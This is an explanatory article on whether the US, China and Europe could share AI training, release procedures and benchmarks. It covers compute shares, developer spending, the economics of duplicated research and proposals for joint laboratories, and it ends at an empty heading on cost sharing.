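# Coordinating AI training, release procedures and benchmarks between rival AI powers

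## The AI powers and what each builds separately

Coordination between rival AI powers means that states competing in artificial intelligence share some of the work that each now does alone. An AI power is a state or bloc that has the chips, companies and researchers to train leading models, or a serious plan to acquire them. In late 2026 the United States and China have these resources, while Europe mostly has a plan to acquire them. Companies in all three places gather much the same data, train similar models, test them for overlapping dangers and then decide, each by its own rules, who may use them. Proposals to share this work range from joint international laboratories, several of which are called "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, to an agreement on how to run a single test.

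### From data to a model in use

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four inputs to such a model: data, algorithms, skilled people and compute (the computing work and the chips that do it).

Developers start by collecting text, images and code, largely from the public internet, and cleaning them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that the costly part is expert labelling, which companies usually produce and own privately. A developer can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, a shortcut called distillation. Developers then run smaller training experiments to settle how many layers the network will have, which data to include and how often the model passes over each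 item. Much of a company's practical knowledge comes from these experiments, including the failed ones.

The final training run is the single large computation that produces the model. Thousands of chips process the data together while a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to improve its predictions. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers send requests to it.

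Analysts measure the size of this work by training compute, a count of arithmetic operations. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on a database of the research nonprofit Epoch AI, counts the operations in the main run and in any later training of the same model, but not in the experiments that came before. The highest estimate so far is about 940 septillion operations (9.4 × 10²⁶), for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models, so a larger run may well exist.

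After the final run, developers train the model further, with human feedback and practice tasks, to make it follow instructions and handle long pieces of work. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the Chinese company Moonshot's October model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, released in July. In those three months, Moonshot gained a good deal of ground on its American rivals without training a new model from scratch. An agreement that covered only final training runs would not have applied to this later training.

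Testing goes on throughout and becomes formal before release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A model's score also depends on the test setup, which is the prompts, tools, time and computing budget it gets. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave the model the same drawing task at each of its three levels of reasoning effort. If two laboratories tested the same model at different levels, their scores would not be directly comparable.

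Some tests check whether a model has dangerous abilities. AI safety institutes, whatever their official names, are government bodies that test advanced models. In July 2026, two of them, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined whether Kimi K3 could, among other things, write code that exploits software flaws. They report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong hacking ability. Customers could already use Kimi K3 by then, but Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

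A release procedure is the set of tests, approvals, safeguards and monitoring that a developer applies before and after it puts a model into use, inside or outside the company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows how far the procedure can vary for a single underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can do this because it runs the model itself, so it can keep monitoring for misuse and tighten the safeguards later. Moonshot cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so it has to build its precautions into the model. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), the company deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

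### Who the powers are in late 2026

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, xAI and Amazon also train large models. Chinese developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, for example, in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, according to CAISI (2026). It had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion by mid-July 2026.

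Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, while most of the strongest American ones are closed, so analysts usually measure the gap between the countries by how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93, because the count keeps running until a better open model appears. Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading closed model that day. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

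Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's own index shows an average gap of four months between the best open and closed models since January 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. These estimates cover different models at different dates, but the choice of test also affects the result. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can leak into training data, which may explain part of the difference. Companies may also hold private models that no outsider has scored. China's lag could be as short as about three months or as long as most of a year, and the difference would matter to a government deciding how much to give away in a joint project.

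The United States and China differ far more in compute than in test scores. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traces where chips go using customs records and data on domestic production. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The 15% that many documents still give for China comes from an Epoch AI count of large chip clusters as of May 2025. China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, though this excludes chips smuggled past US export controls. China thus has about a seventh of the American compute but trails by months, which suggests that chips alone do not determine a country's position.

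Most of the chips also belong to companies rather than governments. The same group estimates that the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a president offered to pool American compute with a rival, the government wouldn't own most of what was being offered.

Europe uses AI about as much as the United States but builds far less of it. The 27 EU states have 5.1% of the world's AI chip compute and the United Kingdom has 1.2%, according to EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026). Per head, the EU produces at most 9% as many large models as the United States. Its public machines are small by the field's standards. Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips, while Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI, puts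 the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The EU plans several "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that Europe and other mid-sized economies, which they call bridge powers, could reach the frontier if they combined these resources. They reason that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same for one country as for ten, so ten countries that train one model together each pay a fraction. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes people who left long ago and may not want to return. The plan would also cut duplication among its members but add one more frontier programme to the world's total, so whether it reduces duplicated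 work overall depends on what each member would have built without it.

### What rivals could coordinate, and how closely

Parties can coordinate on training, release procedures or benchmarks. In each case, from loosest to tightest, they can only exchange information, accept common rules but work separately, or move the work into one shared facility. The table gives an existing example of each combination and lists the participants, because much existing coordination is between allies or within a single bloc.

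| | Exchanging information | Common rules | One shared facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *From China to anyone, in one direction* | The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. *One power's law, which also binds foreign companies* | Jupiter, the supercomputer that the EU and Germany fund together. *Allies only* |
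| **Release procedures** | Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities and threats. *American companies* | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *American, Chinese, European and other companies; voluntary* | The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for 27 member states. *One bloc* |
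| **Benchmarks** | UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly in July 2026. *Two allies, examining a rival's model* | A 2022 specification for measuring how accurately AI systems classify things, from an international standards committee. *The United States and China both sit on the committee* | Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on American and Chinese models. *A private firm; no state has a share in it* |

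Americans and Chinese do have limited common ground in some of these cells. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them, but no outside body can enforce this. The standards committee's specification covers programs that sort items into categories, which are older and much easier to measure than models that work for hours on open-ended tasks. Kimi's weights give an American laboratory the finished product but not the data or failed experiments behind it, which are a large part of what a second developer would have to reproduce.

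There is even less in the right-hand column, where none of the three facilities has the backing of both the American and Chinese governments. The two governments held talks on AI in 2026, and China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, but a joint laboratory would be a much larger step than either.

The central question is which of these things rivals can share, what they would give up by sharing them, and whether sharing would be good. Joint training exposes the weights and the methods, which are what the parties compete over. Common release procedures can let each party keep its weights private, but following them delays a party relative to rivals that don't. Shared benchmarks seem to require giving up the least, because two states can compare results without handing over a model, although a government may not want to show a rival a detailed test of whether a model can build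 a weapon.

Sharing may be possible without being desirable. Duplicated work uses up chips and scarce researchers' time, but it also provides independent checks. The British and American institutes, for example, had no stake in finding that Kimi K3 was safe, and a single joint project would have fewer such outsiders. The parties could use the savings from sharing for safety research or for a larger training run the following year. If they chose the larger run, coordination would have made AI progress cheaper and probably faster. People who think AI already advances too fast for anyone to control would object to that, while those who mainly want its benefits sooner would see it as the reason to coordinate.

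## How much work is duplicated and what pooling would save

Pooling means combining money, chips, data or staff in one effort instead of several. It saves money only on work that the participants would otherwise repeat. Estimating the saving requires searching developers' accounts for costs that several of them pay to get the same result.

### Where a developer's money goes

Epoch AI has split the spending of three developers into broad categories. Its figures for Anthropic are based on press reports of the company's projections. Its figures for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax are more reliable, because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they went public.

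| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total spending** | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| **Compute for research and training** | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| **Compute for running models for users** | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| **Staff** | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| **Other costs** | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

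Compute for research and training is the largest expense at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, but final training runs use only a small part of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that part at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. For each released model, they calculated how many chip-hours its training operations would need at a realistic efficiency and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They then compared the result with the company's total spending on research compute. For OpenAI, final runs came to about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data and models that the company never released.

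These percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, and without it the figure drops to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

Total spending has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). About $19 billion of that went to research and development (IT之家, *消息称OpenAI去年支出340亿美元，研发支出190亿美元*, 2026). OpenAI used its 2025 compute about equally for research and serving users, and its compute commitment for 2026 is about $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's compute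 and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

Final training runs have not always grown with research budgets. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Vladimir Nesov replied in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong,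 that Anthropic's largest models could well have used more.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million by Denain and Wu's method, assuming 25% efficiency and $2 per chip-hour. That is roughly 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, would cost about $2.1 billion, or 4% of OpenAI's compute commitment for the year. The real costs are probably lower, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

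These figures weaken one common argument for a joint project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies combine their final training runs in one partnership, partly because each run would soon cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. Belfield added that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish now attributes a large part of recent capability gains to better algorithms, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). Belfield's other reasons, such as better security and more legitimacy, do not depend on the price of a run.

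### Which costs rivals repeat

Running models for users involves almost no duplicated work, because if two companies merged, they would still need enough chips to serve both sets of customers. Final training runs are heavily duplicated, since several developers pay separately to produce general models with similar abilities.

Experiments are the largest item and the hardest to judge. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are non-rivalrous, meaning one party can use them without leaving less for anyone else. A chip, however, can do only one job at a time. If two laboratories each spend a month of chip time learning that the same idea fails, the second only confirms the first's result. But laboratories also test different ideas, and no major developer publishes a full record of its experiments, so outsiders cannot count the overlap.

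Denain and Wu tried to estimate duplication indirectly. A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend more of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but the share Z.ai spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds. A trusted auditor with access to each company's computing logs could produce a better estimate by matching experiments by topic and adding up the chip-hours spent on those that appear more than once.

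An auditor would also have to allow for timing, because matching a capability later takes less compute than reaching it first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that reaches the same capability four months after the leader needs only about 55% of the leader's compute. Assuming that both developers used as much compute as the leader would therefore overstate the waste.

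### From overlap to savings

Suppose that n developers each spend C a year, and that a share d of each budget goes to work that all of them do. Apart, they spend nC. Together they do the common part once, at a cost of dC, and keep paying for the rest separately, at a cost of n(1 − d)C. They also pay a coordination cost K for negotiation, security, moving data and delay. The difference is the saving:

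saving = (n − 1) × d × C − K

In this example, three developers each spend $10 billion, divided roughly as Anthropic divided its budget in 2025: $4 billion on research and training compute, $3 billion on running models, and $3 billion on staff and other costs. Final training runs take a tenth of the research and training compute, or $0.4 billion, which leaves $3.6 billion for experiments. The example assumes that half of the experiments overlap and that coordination costs $1 billion a year.

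| What the three developers pool | d | Saving before coordination costs | Saving after coordination costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | 4% | $0.8 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| Final runs and the overlapping half of the experiments | 22% | $4.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| All research and training compute | 40% | $8 billion | $7 billion |

With the measured shares, a treaty that merged only the final runs would lose money. The bottom row assumes that all research compute goes into final runs, so it overstates the saving from pooling them by a factor of ten. To save 11% of their combined $30 billion, the developers would also have to share their experiments, which contain the knowledge they guard most closely.

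The formula also assumes developers of equal size. When one is much larger than the others, a pool can save at most what the smaller ones spend. MiniMax and Z.ai together reported spending $357 million on research compute, each over a one-year period, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. If every dollar the two Chinese companies spent had repeated OpenAI's work, merging all three programmes would have saved less than 7% of the total. Including larger Chinese developers such as Alibaba would raise that figure, but China has about a seventh of America's compute, so the limit would stay low. Much more of the duplication is among American companies. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's frontier laboratory each used the equivalent of between 1.0 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. A government that mainly wanted to save money would save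 more by merging its own companies' research than by making a pact with its rival.

### What rivals already reuse

The share d should count only work that rivals would still repeat after using everything already public, and a good deal is public. A laboratory that downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a final training run for free and can spend its money on further training, which can be cheap by comparison. In estimating the cost of OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this further training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base models. The proportion may be higher for newer models, but a developer that starts from someone else's weights still avoids the cost of training the base model.

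Developers also learn from papers, rumours and distillation, and sometimes it is enough to know that a rival has made something work. Epoch AI expects that open models will usually make new frontier abilities widely available within a year. This amounts to an informal pool that needs almost no coordination. It mostly helps followers, because a laboratory at the frontier gains little from weights that are months behind its own. The developer that publishes the weights also pays for the whole training run, so the arrangement lasts only as long as companies such as Moonshot see an advantage in publishing.

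This further lowers the value of a formal agreement between the United States and China, since an agreement would add only what neither side already publishes.

### Research races and joint research

Economists were studying why competitors repeat each other's research long before large AI models existed. In 1979 Glenn Loury modelled a race for a single prize worth V, such as a patent. Each of n firms spends x on research, which gives it a rate h(x) per year of making the discovery. With a discount rate of r, each firm's expected profit is

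V × h(x) / (r + n × h(x)) − x

An extra dollar of research spending brings the discovery forward, which benefits everyone who values it. It also makes the firm more likely to beat its rivals, which only moves the prize from one firm to another. A firm counts both gains, so it spends more than would be best for the group. At the same level of spending, the firm's gain from an extra dollar is 1 + (n − 1)h/r times the group's gain, where n is the number of firms, h is each firm's yearly success rate and r is the yearly discount rate. For two firms with a success rate of 0.5 each and a discount rate of 10%, the ratio is six.

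In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when any firm may enter an industry, the industry can spend more than a planner would on research to lower production costs and still lower them by less. This happens because many firms each pay for much the same small improvement.

AI developers fit these models only in part. A company that is three months behind still finds customers, so the commercial prize does not all go to the winner. Governments may believe the military prize does, and if they act on that belief, they will overspend in the way Loury described. Both models also treat earlier discovery as a benefit. If AI is arriving faster than people can make it safe, the race does harm as well as wasting money.

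Cooperation does not always reduce research, however. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988) modelled two firms that compete for customers but can set their research budgets together. When one firm's research lowers its own production cost by a dollar, it also lowers the rival's by β dollars, with β between 0 and 1. If β is below one half, the firms do less research together than apart, because much of each firm's research would only have won sales from the other. They do more if β is above one half, because a firm deciding alone holds back when most of the benefit leaks to its rival, while firms deciding together count the benefit to both. AI developers follow each other with short lags and reuse much of each other's work, which suggests that much of the benefit of their research leaks to rivals. A pool of them might therefore do more research than its members would separately.

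Charles Jones (1995) included duplication in a model of economic growth, in which the number of new ideas per year is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68% if λ is 0.75. Jones attributed the shortfall to duplication. On that reading, perfect coordination between two equal groups could raise their joint output by up to 19% when λ is 0.75. The true gain would be smaller, because λ may also be low for reasons that a merger does not remove. For example, some steps have to wait for others, and teams inside one large organisation also repeat each other's work. Nobody has a firm estimate of λ for AI research.

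The best-known measurement of a real research pool comes from the chip industry. In 1987 fourteen American semiconductor firms formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing, and the US government contributed about $100 million a year. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996) compared the members with American chip firms that stayed outside, before and after the consortium began. They used company accounts to measure research spending as a share of sales, and allowed for lasting differences between firms and industry-wide changes each year. They reasoned that spending would rise if the consortium mainly committed its members to research that each would have left to the others, and would fall if it mainly let them share results. They found that spending fell by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%.

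Firms chose whether to join, and most members were large, so other changes affecting large chipmakers after 1987 could explain part of the fall. Still, 9% is close to the 11% in the worked example, which suggests that a research pool can save a substantial amount of money. The chipmakers had easier conditions, though, because all fourteen answered to one government and shared manufacturing methods while keeping their own chip designs. AI laboratories have no comparable division, because the methods they would share are a large part of what makes one company's model better than another's.

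### When duplication is worth its cost

Richard Nelson argued in 1961 for running several research projects in parallel when nobody can tell in advance which approach will work. Suppose each of five independent projects has a 30% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. A single merged project would need the same 83% chance of success to do as well.

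Running several projects in parallel raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but by much less if the projects aren't independent. AI developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and use the same basic design for their networks. Suppose five projects all depend on one idea that has a 50% chance of being right, and each has a 60% chance of success if it is. Each project then has a 30% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%, compared with about 83% if the projects were independent.

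Nelson thought parallel work was most useful in the early stages, when trials are cheap and informative, and that the sponsor should drop the weaker designs before the expensive stage. In AI, that would mean rivals keep their experiments separate and merge their final training runs. Merging the final runs would lose the least variety, but it would also save the least, because experiments take up most of the money. A joint laboratory could keep several teams and let them disagree, as long as its managers did not close the unpopular ones early.

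Separate laboratories also check each other's results. When two of them get the same result with different code and different data, a programming error is an unlikely explanation. In a joint project, a flaw in the shared training data or software would reach every member's model. A thief who broke into one site would get everyone's weights, and a member government that withdrew could halt the whole programme.

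By the same arithmetic, parallel projects can raise the risk of an accident. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of releasing a model that does serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A single project with the same standards would have a 5% chance. More attempts help in finding a cure or a better safety method, because only one has to succeed. But each further project adds to the risk of a catastrophe unless the projects catch each other's mistakes.

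### Whether savings would speed up AI

For companies in a race, the obvious use for spare chips is more research on stronger models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that can help estimate how much this would speed up software progress. In the formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute includes only what is used for research.

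In the worked example, each developer initially sees only the results of its own $3.6 billion of experiments. After pooling, the three run $7.2 billion of distinct experiments and share all the results. With the same staff and none of the savings reinvested, twice as much research compute multiplies each member's rate of progress by 2^0.45, a gain of 37%. If they also put the $3.4 billion saving into new experiments, the gain is 63%. The real gains would be smaller to the extent that findings already leak between companies, and larger if the staff also worked better together.

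Other work supports this worry. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, so spare chips would speed up both. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli applied Greenblatt's formula to that estimate and, after accounting for the growth in research compute, put AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli concluded that this favours rules that restrict research compute.

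Supporters of pooling can reply that the members could reserve the savings for safety work. Such work took only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the three developers in the example spent the same share, together they would spend $0.72 billion on safety. Adding a quarter of the saving would more than double that amount, and adding all of it would increase the amount nearly sixfold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced these measurements, notes that the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

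A promise to spend the savings on safety is easy to evade because money is interchangeable. A company could accept $1 billion for safety research and move $1 billion of its own from safety to capabilities. A limit on total capabilities research would prevent this, and Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to check compliance. Each company logs its computing jobs, sorts them into capabilities and other work, and publishes the totals for an outside auditor to verify. In their illustration, a company devotes about two thirds of its compute to capabilities research without a limit and 20% with one. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even when a company tries hard to deceive. That is accurate enough to confirm a cut from two thirds to 20%, but it may be too coarse to protect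 a safety budget, which at Anthropic was only 6% of research compute.

Auditors also need a definition of safety work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities research than exempt a dangerous one. Under that rule, some real safety work would count against the capabilities allowance.

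A limit would also have to be tighter for a pool than for separate companies, because shared results make each experiment more productive. In the example, the three developers spent $10.8 billion on experiments before they pooled, and they would have to cut that to $3.6 billion to keep each member's progress at its old rate.

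## Choosing who joins, pays for and controls a joint training project

The members of a pool decide whether its savings pay for safety research or larger training runs, so its membership and voting rules matter a great deal. Whoever drafts a joint project's charter must decide its purpose, who can join, how to split costs and votes, who owns the results, and whether members may keep training large models of their own. Researchers have published a range of answers since 2023 and disagree most about whether rivals should be in the same project.

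### The main proposals

People have used "CERN for AI" to describe very different plans. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two separate bodies. A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI and make it available to countries that could not afford to develop it. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, would bring researchers together to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a worldwide legal monopoly on developing advanced AI.

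Belfield thinks CERN is a poor comparison because AI has far more military uses than particle physics, and instead models an American-led partnership on the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as its model. Forethought defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to build frontier models without the United States or China.

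| Proposal | Purpose | Members, and the place of rivals | Money and votes | Results | Large training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier AI Collaborative** (Ho and colleagues) | Wider access to advanced AI | A broad coalition; states likely to use AI for war may stay outside | Governments, aid programmes and companies pay; votes left open | Members and poorer countries get access | Allowed, perhaps under stricter rules |
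| **AI Safety Project** (Ho and colleagues) | Safety research | Probably the US and UK first; rivals invited later | Members contribute jointly; votes left open | Safety findings are public; members own or license the rest | Allowed, and the project depends on it for models to study |
| **MAGIC** (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Advanced AI that is safe by design | Every state may join; rivals inside, with the US and China as possible champions | Member states support it jointly under a treaty | All signatories share the benefits | Banned above a compute limit |
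| **Allied partnership** (Belfield) | Frontier models | The US and its allies; rivals outside, with inspection agreements in the last phase | Governments and companies pay; the US decides | The US has first access; allies get access or licensed weights | Allowed, but the project gets the best chips first |
| **Intelsat for AGI** (Forethought) | AGI, and eventually superintelligence | Nine founders; China invited as a later member | Members buy shares; the US has 52% of votes | Shareholders earn a return | Banned for members |
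| **Bridge-power partnership** (Abecassis and colleagues) | Frontier models independent of the US and China | Mid-sized economies; both rivals outside | Shared costs, collective governance | Guaranteed access for members | Too costly for most members alone |

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, proposed a looser arrangement in 2024, in which many countries and companies would merge their resources into one civilian AI effort that could still operate from several sites. He wants the technology to serve the whole world's interests, which implies that rivals could join. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for a European laboratory to work on trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would start with EU states and close partners such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and exclude the United States and China. The centre put the cost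 at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

### What the project is for

A joint project's purpose determines how much its members must reveal to one another. A shared computing centre for science requires the least, because a team simulating proteins needs chip time, not a rival's model. Safety research requires more. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities by sending requests to a model on its owner's servers. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights, but an older model is often enough. Rivals could therefore run a safety laboratory together without handing over their newest systems, whereas building a joint frontier model would require them to share methods, data and weights.

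A safety laboratory still depends on companies that may not want to help it, because visiting researchers could copy a model's weights or train an imitation on its outputs. The laboratory could also draw safety staff away from the companies that build the most dangerous models, where they can do the most good. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers hold posts in both places, but are unsure whether the project would justify diverting staff.

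Some safety findings also make models stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine their proposed laboratory finding a way to make a smaller opaque model equally capable, which would be easier to keep within bounds. Applying the same method to the largest existing models would produce much more capable ones. They would have the laboratory vet research before sharing it with other scientists, including those from member countries. So even a safety laboratory would hold secrets that member countries might want for themselves.

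Instead of training its own models, the Collaborative could buy access to companies' models on behalf of its members, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could also use access as a diplomatic incentive, offering it to states that agree to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict military uses. But a model that can protect a country's power grid from hackers could probably also be used to attack one. Ho and colleagues also note that poorer countries lack infrastructure, training and local software firms, and they doubt that a Collaborative would help these countries more than other development spending would.

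Mid-sized countries can download open-weight models, which is cheaper than any joint frontier project. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments will probably stop their companies from publishing weights once the models become useful enough as weapons. Licences can also forbid military use. Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability and then published the weights, which is some evidence that publication won't be stopped early. But a European defence ministry that relied on such models would be betting that Moonshot will keep publishing weights for years, and that the Chinese government will keep allowing it.

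### Which countries belong

A monopoly needs the widest possible membership, because any capable country outside it can continue training. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC together, and that the project should promise early on to admit all other countries. They also want it to be one of the most secure sites in the world, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both powers. Because broad membership conflicts with tight security, they would open the ban on outside training to many states but restrict access to the research. A Chinese official could then have a say in the treaty even if few Chinese scientists were allowed into the building. The paper does not address whether the powers would agree to this.

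Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage. The partnership would start with the United States and liberal democracies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and would build up in five phases:

1. The members agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster and train one frontier model.
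3. If the pilot succeeds, they pay for a larger cluster and a new model.
4. They fold in the remaining private and national projects among allies.
5. They make agreements with adversaries.

The last phase resembles arms control and does not make China a member. The partnership could reassure a rival, without giving it the model, by telling it when a training run will start, how long it will last and how much compute it will use, and by sharing edited results of safety tests.

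Forethought would exclude China only from the founding group, although its position is often described as excluding China altogether. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought leaves China out at first because it assumes the United States would refuse to include it, but would encourage China to join later. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to make it easier for China to join. This is a large concession because Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips and no other place has as much to bargain with.

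Forethought also compares this coalition with a UN project. It would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would need more concessions to authoritarian governments, and a Security Council veto could paralyse it. A small group can reach agreement faster, but the value of that speed depends on how China responds, which the founders would not control.

The allies need bargaining power with the United States. Forethought proposes that the other democracies form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States as one party. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. Belfield doubts how effective such threats would be, since Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence against China. Dependence would also be a problem for a partnership of mid-sized economies that tried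 to do without American chips or cloud services. Abecassis and colleagues accept that such a partnership might have to rent computing power at first, and warn that this dependence grows more dangerous with time.

Membership also determines how much duplicated work a project removes. Most of the duplication is among American companies, so an allied project that absorbed them could remove a good deal of it. A partnership of countries without a frontier developer would remove little, because its members mostly have nothing to merge. The main reason to form one is to make its members more independent.

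### How members share costs and votes

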